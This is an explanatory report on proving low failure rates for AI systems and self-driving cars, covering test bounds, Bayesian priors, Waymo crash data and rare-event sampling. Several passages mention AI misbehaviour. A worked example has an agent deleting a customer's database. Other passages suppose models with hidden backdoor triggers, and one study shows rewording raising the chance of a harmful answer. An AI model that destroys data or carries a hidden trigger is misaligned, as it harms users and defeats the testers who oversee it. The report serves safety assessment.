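An agent's tasks are harder to speed up because the agent spends part of its time waiting for programs, websites and people. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They then asked another model to pick the real run from pairs of coding runs, one real and one simulated. With a basic simulator, it picked the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time. When the simulator also had the original code and records of past tool responses, among other aids, this rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give.

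Testing a long task in pieces can also save time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers dangerous projects that an agent would have to complete in stages, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. For each stage, testers prepare the starting situation and check whether the agent can complete the stage.

Suppose a project has four stages, and the agent fails all ten trials at each. At 97.5 percent confidence, this record can't rule out a success rate of 8.8 percent at every stage. At that rate, the agent would get through all four stages in a row about once in 16,600 tries. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it could make up to 169 attempts at individual stages and still have at most a 1 percent chance of finishing the project. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only ten attempts. So 40 short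 trials can put a useful limit on the agent's chance of finishing a long project, but that limit depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The calculation also assumes that the agent's success rate at a stage is never higher in real use than from the prepared start, whatever it has learned along the way, which the trials don't test.

### A billion queries a day

At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion queries a day would have 1,000 failures every day. Three million failure-free test queries can't rule out that rate, and they amount to just over four minutes of the service's traffic. After that test, an observer with no prior knowledge, like the one Littlewood and Strigini describe, would give the model only an even chance of getting through its first four minutes of use without a failure.

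To show that failures will average no more than one per day, the developer needs three billion failure-free trials, or three days' worth of traffic. To show no more than one per year, the developer needs about 1.1 trillion, or three years' worth. For any system and any period, showing an average of no more than one failure per period takes three periods' worth of failure-free traffic.

Whether 1,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on what the failures are. A shop might tolerate 1,000 wrong answers about its opening hours, but nobody would accept 1,000 sets of working instructions for a biological weapon. To judge whether a limit per query is strict enough, a regulator therefore needs to know how many queries there will be and how much harm each failure does. If an agent handles 1,000 day-long tasks a day, a bound of one failure in 1,000 tasks limits the average to one failure a day.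 Testing to that bound costs $300,000, as the table shows.

### What the bound assumes

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, the test inputs match real use, and the judge catches every failure. If any of these conditions isn't met, the true failure rate may be much higher than the bound the formula gives.

Test results are often not independent, because test writers produce many versions of the same prompt. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent.

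Repeating prompts can weaken the bound far more. Suppose a developer reaches three million samples by running 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each. If the model always fails on some prompts and never on others, the repeats add no information, and the bound is three in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Kaur similarly argues that when experts attack a model by adapting each attempt to the last reply, a campaign of 100 attempts counts as one trial.

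A bound also applies only to the version that produced the failure-free record. If the model, its instructions or its tools change, testing has to start over, at least until someone shows that the change doesn't matter. An agent that builds up memories as it works may change without any update, and then testers have to measure its failure rate at several points as they accumulate. A developer who retests often can also eventually pass by luck. If the true failure rate stays exactly at the limit, each attempt has a 5 percent chance of passing, and 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one pass. The regulator therefore needs to see the results of every attempt.

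If the test leaves out a type of query that makes up 1 percent of real use, the model could fail on every query of that type and have an overall failure rate of 1 percent, however many failure-free trials the developer had collected on the other types. Differences in the test environment matter too, and they were probably the main reason Williams and colleagues' forecast for one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times too low.

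A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the bound, and one that misses nine in ten multiplies it by ten. If nobody knows how many failures the judge misses, the clean record supports no bound. One remedy is to recheck a random sample of the judge's verdicts with a more reliable method and correct for the errors. To reach the same bound on the coding sessions this way, Li and colleagues needed 896 reliable verdicts instead of 3,045, but had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. This is worthwhile for short queries, where running the model costs less than checking the answer, but probably not for day-long tasks.

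## What prior evidence and operating experience add

The rule of three does not account for what an inspector knew before the test. It therefore requires as many clean trials for a shutdown program of 200 hand-written lines as for a network with a billion weights, even if engineers have checked every line of the program. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities as results come in.

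The prior is hard to choose, and the conclusion depends heavily on it when the test produces no failures. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. However, an expert on safety software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

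### The worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who makes one statement they can defend, such as that they are 90 percent confident the system meets its design goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the system never fails, and the regulator wants to know whether its failure probability is below p. A system that never fails is certain to get through n trials. A system with failure probability x gets through them with probability (1 − x)^n. Among the systems that break the limit, those just above p are the most likely to produce a clean record, so the worst prior puts all of the remaining probability, 1 − θ, there. Bayes' theorem then gives

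confidence that the failure probability is below p = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a more general version for a system that meets a design goal ε instead of never failing. Their worst prior puts the probability mass θ exactly at ε, so (1 − ε)^n multiplies θ in both places. Setting ε to zero gives the formula above.

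Prior confidence of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and a target of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 11. Each clean trial multiplies them by 1/(1 − p), where p is the limit. For a limit of one in a million, the test therefore needs about ln 11 divided by p, or 2.4 million, clean trials. Without the prior, 99 percent confidence takes 4.6 million.

| Prior confidence that the system never fails | Clean trials needed |
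|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 million |
| 50% | 4.6 million |
| 90% | 2.4 million |
| 95% | 1.7 million |
| 99% | None |

Zhao and colleagues caution that the two kinds of confidence mean different things. The 4.6 million trials would detect a system at the limit 99 times in 100. If the prior is right, the 2.4 million trials make it 99 percent probable that this particular system is below the limit.

The design goal also has to be much stricter than the limit. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the failure probability is below a goal of one in 100 million, the test still takes about 2.4 million trials. If the goal is only one in 2 million, the test takes 4.8 million, more than it would without the prior. No number of clean trials can support a limit stricter than the goal.

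Choosing a pessimistic prior by intuition can make an assessor far too confident in a system. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who assumes that a faulty system would fail on every demand. After a single success, this assessor would have to conclude that the system is perfect.

### What a little doubt costs

An expert who is 99 percent confident that a failure probability is below one in 100,000 can't conclude that one in 1,000 is a safe figure to use, because the other 1 percent could include a system that always fails. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues had met this mistaken inference in real safety assessments, and they examine it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. If the expert has doubt x about the claim that the failure probability is below y, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as x + y −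 xy, which here is about one in 100.

A short test removes most of this risk. In one example, an expert is 99 percent confident that a system fails on no more than one in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the worst-case chance of failure on a demand is 1.05 percent. After 50 demands without a failure, it is 0.057 percent, close to the expert's limit of 0.05 percent. Testing quickly rules out systems that fail often, but claims about failure rates too low to test still rely on the prior.

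The prior can still be wrong, even for expensive, heavily checked systems. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, recall that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. A manufacturer that wants a certificate also has a reason to report high confidence. A regulator could instead look at how many earlier systems that passed the same checks later proved faulty, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but there is little such history for learned policies.

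### Could a trained network be perfect?

The 90 percent in the worked example is a probability of perfection. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. The advantage of this claim is that it doesn't weaken over a long life. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of surviving n demands as

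P(survive n) = P(perfect) + (1 − P(perfect))(1 − q)^n

where q is the failure probability if the software is faulty. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. A system that will face 10,000 demands in its life has a 90 percent chance of surviving them all if its failure probability is about one in 100,000, or if its probability of perfection is 90 percent.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence of perfection rather than of any particular failure rate. A proof can show that a fault is absent, but not how often a fault it missed would cause a failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe an expert who might believe a program is perfect because it does something simple, has a simple design and has been formally verified.

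None of this describes a network that drives a car. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that such software can't be expected to be free of faults. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assume a lowest possible error rate above zero. They note that even the best available pedestrian detectors kept making mistakes, and that a network only approximates the right answer, from limited data and imperfect sensors. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary can't be perfect even in principle, because it gives every possible text, including forbidden ones, some probability.

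Some very small networks are exceptions. A network that takes two sensor readings with 256 levels each has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a tester could try them all. For larger networks, it makes more sense to seek perfection in a simpler system around the network. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini describe a monitor that brakes when laser sensors detect a fixed obstacle approaching too quickly. They think such a monitor could plausibly be perfect for a vehicle in a mine or factory, but not in city traffic, where the dangers are more complicated and passengers also want to arrive on time. For an agent, the equivalent might be a short hand-written check that blocks every command to delete the production database. Even if that check worked perfectly, it would not stop the agent from misleading a customer.

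An assessor could also settle for high confidence in a very low failure rate, which Zhao calls quasi-perfection. But that confidence requires evidence about failure rates, which the assessor lacked to begin with. The worst-case prediction also cannot fall below the rate the assessor chose, so if that was one in 1,000, a billion demands without a failure would not bring it any lower.

### 275 million miles

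Driving is the best-documented test of these methods on a learned policy. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) repeats their example of a fleet of 100 cars, which would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars were 20 percent safer than people, allowing for deaths during the test, would take about 5 billion miles, or more than two centuries for the same fleet.

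Zhao and colleagues repeated the first calculation with a prior. An assessor who was 90 percent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than people would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who was only 10 percent confident would need 476 million. They suggested that the higher confidence might come from simple, separately verified safety systems backing up the network.

The reduction in required miles disappears once deaths occur. About 43 deaths would be expected over the 5 billion miles, and with that many, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles. The assessor's statement leaves open the possibility that a good car causes only one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Under the worst prior, a good car has exactly that rate, so 43 deaths are very strong evidence that the car isn't a good one.

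How companies record failures also affects what an assessor can conclude. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that can fail either by intervening when it shouldn't or by missing a danger. If the log records only that one failure occurred, the assessor's confidence drops but recovers with further clean operation. If the log also records the type of failure, one version of the method permanently reduces confidence to zero, because the prior allows that type of failure to be impossible in a good system. Stating a minimum rate for each type prevents this. An assessor working from the vaguer log can therefore reach a conclusion that the full facts wouldn't support, so regulators have good reason to require detailed logs.

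### What the driverless fleets have shown

The evidence eventually came from commercial service. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's figure of 841 fewer crashes with injuries. The counts below are calculated from the published reductions. The intervals are calculated as if crashes were independent and the human benchmark were exact.

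| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 185 | About 1,026 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Airbag deployed | About 78 | About 435 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Peer-reviewed studies covering fewer miles also found lower rates of injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues. The first, over 7.1 million miles, found 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The second, over 56.7 million miles, found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to Waymo, a statistically significant result based on a small number of events.

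Waymo's own staff produce many of these comparisons, so independent studies using other data are useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That rate implies about 64 driverless crashes, which puts the 68 percent reduction within an interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the human rate came from about 222 billion miles in the same places and years, and the crashes counted were those serious enough to report to the police.

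Drivers in general include bad drivers in old cars, so comparing Waymo with drivers of new cars is a tougher test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance.

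These data settle the question for injuries in general, airbag crashes and serious injuries, at least for the fleet as a whole, but individual cities are harder to judge. In the insurance institute's study, Austin was the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. The fleet's total of serious-injury crashes was still three in June, so Austin had apparently still had none in what were by then 21 million miles. That lowers the upper bound on Austin's serious-injury crash rate from 0.19 to 0.14 per million miles, just below the March human benchmark of 0.17. Atlanta's upper bound is 0.35, still above its benchmark of 0.23.

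The data can't show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Even if Waymo had no deaths, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.1, and a single fatal crash would raise it to about 1.7. City streets have fewer deaths per mile than rural roads, so the right benchmark is probably lower than the national rate.

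The big drop in serious injuries is some evidence about deaths, and an assessor could use it as a prior. If the assessor started out 90 percent confident that the cars have at most a twentieth as many fatal crashes as people, about 72 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. But the crashes that kill may differ from those that injure, and the record covers only urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

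### Releasing a system in stages

Waymo started carrying passengers on a small scale and expanded, without first driving 275 million test miles. New aircraft enter service the same way. Rushby and colleagues explain that flight tests might cover about 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type may eventually make hundreds of millions. The tests need only support confidence in the first six months of a small fleet, and experience from those months then supports confidence in the next stage, with a larger fleet.

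Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how large each stage can be. Take an assessor with some prior confidence that the system is perfect, who wants 95 percent confidence that the next stage will pass without a mishap. Under the worst prior, only the size of the next stage relative to all past operation matters:

| Next stage, as a multiple of all past operation | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
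| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

Small steps need little prior confidence, but very large ones depend on it almost entirely. With 92 percent prior confidence, a fleet of constant size that has run for two months can run for another ten, which brings its total operation to six times the present amount. A growing fleet reaches that limit sooner. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the present total takes √6, or about 2.4, times as long. After one year of such growth, the assessor can look ahead about 17 months, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

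Perfection isn't a credible prior for a learned driving policy, but the method works as an approximation early on. In one example, the assessor is 80 percent confident that the accident rate is below one per 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10 percent risk of an accident in each stage. Each stage can then be up to three times as large as all the previous stages combined. One car drives for a month, then three cars drive for a month, then nine. Those 13 car-months support another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars. The approximation holds for about the first 100 car-months, after which even an accident rate the assessor considers acceptable adds noticeably to the risk.

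Under this method, one early mishap reduces confidence to zero. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini think that is reasonable at first, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car meant to have fewer than one in 100 million kilometres. Later, even a good car will have accidents, and the method can't account for them. Before the release, a regulator needs to decide how many failures, and of what severity, will stop it.

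### Who takes the early risk

The first car has no operating record when it is deployed, so any judgment about its first month depends entirely on the prior. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe a circular problem in which only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty, but the uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. They would base the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, sound engineering, feedback from use and the company's safety culture.

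Deploying in stages limits how many people get hurt. Suppose new driving software causes serious crashes ten times as often as human drivers do in Waymo's cities, or about 2.1 per million miles. A pilot of 100,000 miles would cause 0.2 such crashes on average. Waymo's fleet drove about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, and with that software it would have caused more than 100. The pilot is better, but it still exposes a few people to the software while its safety is most uncertain, including pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

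Staged release works less well for language models. A busy service can complete a stage of a million queries in a minute or two, before anyone has time to look for failures, so each stage needs a minimum time as well as a minimum number of queries. Staging also gives less protection when a single failure could be catastrophic, because that failure may happen in the first stage.

### When the software changes

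Developers of self-driving cars update their software often, and strictly speaking, testing must start again after each update. Some of the old evidence may still help if the new version is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues analyzed this situation for a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough on its own to support the claim that the old version's fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

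If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs 19 million miles without a death, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million. That is more than the 69 million the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor no longer claims 90 percent confidence that the version being assessed meets the design goal, only 80 percent confidence that it is at least as good as its predecessor. A developer with strong evidence about the new version itself would do better to start a new assessment from that evidence.

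Confidence of 99 percent is hard to justify after retraining, because, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini warn, repairs to a learned system may make its failure rate go up and down without any clear improvement. At the pace of spring 2026, Waymo's fleet would take about five weeks to drive 19 million miles and ten months to drive 170 million. With no prior evidence, the fleet would have to drive the full 275 million miles without a death, which would take 16 months, and the company would have to leave the software unchanged throughout.

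## Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Most runs in a test for rare failures end well, so most of the testing effort goes to runs that don't fail. Two statistical methods reduce the effort spent on those runs. In importance sampling, the tester changes the system or the mix of inputs to make failures far more common, then corrects the estimated failure rate for that change. In multilevel splitting, the tester drops runs that look safe and copies those that are heading toward failure. Both methods come from fields such as physics and finance, and researchers have been adapting them to language models since 2024.

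### What a plain estimate costs

The rule of three gives an upper bound from a test with no failures. Estimating the failure rate itself takes many more runs, because the tester has to see failures and count them. In n independent runs with a small failure probability p, the tester expects np failures, and the count typically varies by about √(np). The typical relative error is therefore

√(np) / np = 1 / √(np)

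To bring this down to 10 percent, the tester needs np to be 100. If the failure probability is one in 10,000, that takes a million runs. A test with no failures needs only 30,000 runs to support an upper bound of one in 10,000.

For a probability of one in a billion, the same rule gives 100 billion runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure to explain why nobody can check estimates of very rare failures by brute force. Even after 100 billion runs, about one estimate in three will be off by more than 10 percent.

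### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that the system produces the output x, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts x as a failure and 0 if not. The failure probability μ is the sum over all outputs:

μ = Σ p(x) h(x)

The tester now picks another distribution q, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

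The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's outputs. So the tester runs the proposal n times, scores each failure as p(x)/q(x) and every other output as zero, and averages the scores. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the output's weight. A failure that the proposal makes 1,000 times more likely has a weight of 1/1,000.

This estimate is unbiased, which means that if many testers repeated the procedure, their results would average out to exactly μ. That is true of any proposal that can produce every failure the real system can produce. How much the testers would disagree with each other depends on the variance:

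Variance = (1/n) × [Σ p(x)² h(x) / q(x) − μ²]

Because q(x) is in the denominator, the sum becomes very large if the proposal rarely produces a failure that the real system produces fairly often. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the real system. Every weight would then equal μ, and a single run would give the exact answer, but building that proposal requires knowing μ.

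Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts that a tester can think about separately. Let r be the share of the proposal's runs that fail, and let D measure how far its mix of failures departs from the real mix (D is zero if they match). Then

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

If half of the proposal's runs fail, and its failures occur in the same proportions as the real system's, reaching a relative error of 10 percent takes 100 runs instead of a million. If the real system nearly always fails in one particular way, but only a tenth of the proposal's failures are of that kind, D is 9 and the same precision takes 1,900 runs. That is still far fewer than a million, so even a fairly poor proposal can be worth using.

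The weights are hard to control for language models because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each token in a 200-token answer is 5 percent more likely under the real model than under the proposal, the answer's weight is about 17,000, and an agent's run can contain many thousands of tokens.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

The main danger is a proposal that leaves out an important kind of failure. In the example of the agent that deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 runs, nine in ten deletions happen because the agent retries a failed command in the wrong folder, and the rest happen because it misreads a request to tidy up. The tester knows only about the misread requests and builds a proposal that makes this mistake in half of all runs and behaves like the normal agent in the other half.

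| Cause of deletion | Real probability | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.00002 |
| Retry in the wrong folder | 9 in 100,000 | 4.5 in 100,000 | 2 |

In 1,000 runs, the tester sees about 500 deletions from misread requests. The estimated rate is one in 100,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval of only about 6 percent on either side, but the true rate is ten times higher.

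There is a 4.4 percent chance that the 1,000 runs include a retry in the wrong folder. Such a retry, with its weight of 2, raises the estimate to about one in 500, which is 20 times the true rate. The average over many testers is still exactly right, but about 96 testers in 100 would report a tenth of the true rate, with a narrow interval around it.

The usual warning signs don't appear either. Testers often check how evenly the weight is spread over the failures they have seen, and here it is spread perfectly evenly. Yang and colleagues show the same thing in a small example where most batches of samples miss the neglected failures. They warn that testers can't use the observed weights to certify that a proposal covers failures nobody has observed.

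Running the proposal more times is a slow way to find retry failures. The tester would need about 67,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one, twice as many as with the unaltered agent. A better check is to run the unaltered agent 30,000 times. If the estimate of one in 100,000 were right, those runs would produce 0.3 deletions on average, but they will actually produce about three, mostly of the kind the tester didn't know about.

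For failures that nobody has thought of, importance sampling gives a worse upper bound than plain testing. A failure that appeared in none of the 1,000 runs without retry failures has a probability of at most 0.3 percent under the proposal. The real agent could fail this way twice as often, so the bound is 0.6 percent. A thousand runs of the unaltered agent would have given a bound of 0.3 percent.

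A high estimate is much better evidence than a low one, because an unbiased estimate that can't go below zero can rarely be far too high. If it came out at more than 20 times the true rate in over 5 percent of tests, those tests alone would pull its average above the true rate. So a regulator who rejects a system only when the estimate is more than 20 times the legal limit will reject a compliant system at most 5 percent of the time, however bad the proposal, provided the judge doesn't raise false alarms. There is no similar limit on how often an estimate can be far too low, so importance sampling is better suited to failing systems than to passing them.

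### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no altered system, but it does need a score that shows how close a run came to failure. For a car approaching a pedestrian in a simulator, the score could be the smallest gap between them. If the car hits the pedestrian in one encounter in a million, a tester can reach that figure in six steps of one in ten:

1. Simulate 1,000 encounters and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among those 100 becomes the first threshold, which one encounter in ten reaches.
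2. Build the group back up to 1,000 by copying the survivors and varying the copies a little, for instance by having the pedestrian step out slightly earlier. Discard any variation that no longer reaches the threshold.
3. Keep the closest 100 of the new group and set the second threshold in the same way.
4. Repeat until the threshold is a collision.

Reaching each threshold requires reaching the one before, so the probabilities multiply:

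P(collision) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(level 6 | level 5) = 0.1⁶ = one in a million

With 1,000 runs per step, each step has a relative error of about 9.5 percent, and six independent steps have a combined error of about 23 percent. To reduce the combined error to 10 percent, the tester needs 5,400 runs per step, or about 32,000 in all, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The real saving is smaller because copies of the same run resemble each other and so carry less information than the same number of independent runs.

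Splitting can miss failures in much the same way as importance sampling. If the 100 survivors of the first step all involve pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vans, the later steps will sample that situation thoroughly. A case where a cyclist seems to be at a safe distance until the last half second may never be among the survivors.

A suitable score can also be hard to find. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. It is easy to tell whether the agent did so, but there is no natural measure of how close it came. The perfect score would be the probability of failure from the run's current point, but at the start of the run, that is the probability the tester is trying to estimate. A model with a hidden trigger may also give no sign of progress toward failure, because entering half of the secret phrase has no more effect than entering none of it.

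### Simulated driving

Driving suits both methods better than most tasks do, because a simulator can supply the situations, the probabilities and the score. If another driver cuts in sharply on one merge in 10,000, and the simulator raises this to one in ten, each sharp cut-in has a weight of 0.001. If 10,000 simulated merges then produce 20 crashes, all after sharp cut-ins, the estimate is 20 × 0.001 / 10,000, or two crashes per million merges. Plain sampling would take about 10 million merges to produce 20 crashes.

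The weights are only as accurate as the traffic model used to compute them. If real drivers cut in sharply ten times as often as they do in the model, the true rate of crashes from sharp cut-ins is ten times the estimate.

Fast simulators have made the saving less important for some tests. Xiong and colleagues reported a training run in 2026 that covered 25 million simulated kilometres an hour. At the serious-injury crash rate of Waymo's real fleet, 100 such crashes would take about 7 billion miles, which a tester could simulate at that speed in 20 days. But that run included no camera images. Tests that must produce realistic images for every moment of driving run much more slowly, so importance sampling and splitting are still worth using for them.

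### Where the work on language models began

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how to estimate the probability that a model produces a certain kind of output, over an exactly specified distribution of inputs, when that output is too rare to find by plain sampling.

They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them eight kinds of random token strings, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction for the next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of string, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities, too few in most cases for plain sampling to see the event even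 once.

One approach, importance sampling over inputs, searches for strings that make the target token likely. The other, activation extrapolation, does not need to find such a string. Its best version recorded the network's internal activity just before each output, split each record into two parts, and recombined parts from different runs as if they were independent. This turned 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which produced the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

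Wu and Hilton remain interested in the less accurate approach because searching for a failure is sometimes hopeless. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns its input into a scrambled code. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but it is easy to calculate how rare that code is. A well-hidden trigger for a failure may be just as hard to find. They suggest that a developer could define a mix of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might meet, and estimate the chance of a catastrophe on that mix without finding the input that causes it.

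Their experiments are far from that. The tokens in each input were independent of each other, unlike words in real text, and each rare event was a single token, which a developer could simply filter out.

### Estimators that err high or low

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a new estimator on the same three models. It applies multilevel splitting to the network's internal activity, using a score that measures how far the target token is from being the top choice. They found that the best estimator depends on how heavily the evaluation penalises underestimates.

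Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs using the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real test. Parulekar and Liu designed a family of penalties that stay finite at zero, with a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

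When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator did better than Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, and so seldom incurs the larger penalty.

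Most regulators would presumably prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate the probability of catastrophic failure. But a developer who can choose the estimator would prefer one that errs low, and could run several and submit the lowest figure. A rule that relies on such estimates would have to specify the estimator, or at least the penalty for judging estimators, before anyone sees the results. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Some of the "true" probabilities they used for scoring are uncertain, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

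### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The next step was to estimate the chance of a harmful answer from models that people use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests, without trying to trick the models. For each request, they first took each model's most likely answer and then sampled 10,000 answers. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

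| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a test records only one answer per request, the second and third models appear equally safe, and all but the smallest model appear to refuse almost everything. Repeated sampling contradicts both conclusions, although a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 tries is still rare.

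The experiment took more than 15 million answers, so Angell and colleagues looked for a way to estimate the same probabilities with fewer. They sampled from an altered version of each model that gives harmful answers more often but otherwise stays close to the original, then reweighted the results to estimate the original model's probabilities. They tuned the altered version on a tenth of the requests, aiming for low variance in the estimates. The reweighted estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and generally agreed with those from plain sampling. Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

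The agreement is good evidence for probabilities of about one in 1,000 or more. Below that, the plain estimates are too imprecise to provide much of a check. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000, and if the true probability is one in 10,000, the tester should expect only one harmful answer in a sample of that size.

Rewording a request could greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimate rose from 2 in 10,000 to 45 percent with one rewording. For another request, Phi-4's estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The figure of 5 in a trillion is too small to check by plain sampling, and a proposal that missed one kind of harmful answer could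 easily have produced it. Whether or not that figure is right, a regulator can't draw conclusions about a topic from one phrasing.

Yang and colleagues studied even rarer events by choosing ones whose true probability they could calculate, such as a certain token appearing anywhere in a short text. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Their proposal was also an altered copy of the model, but they could build it without any examples of the rare event. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, counting the work of building the proposal.

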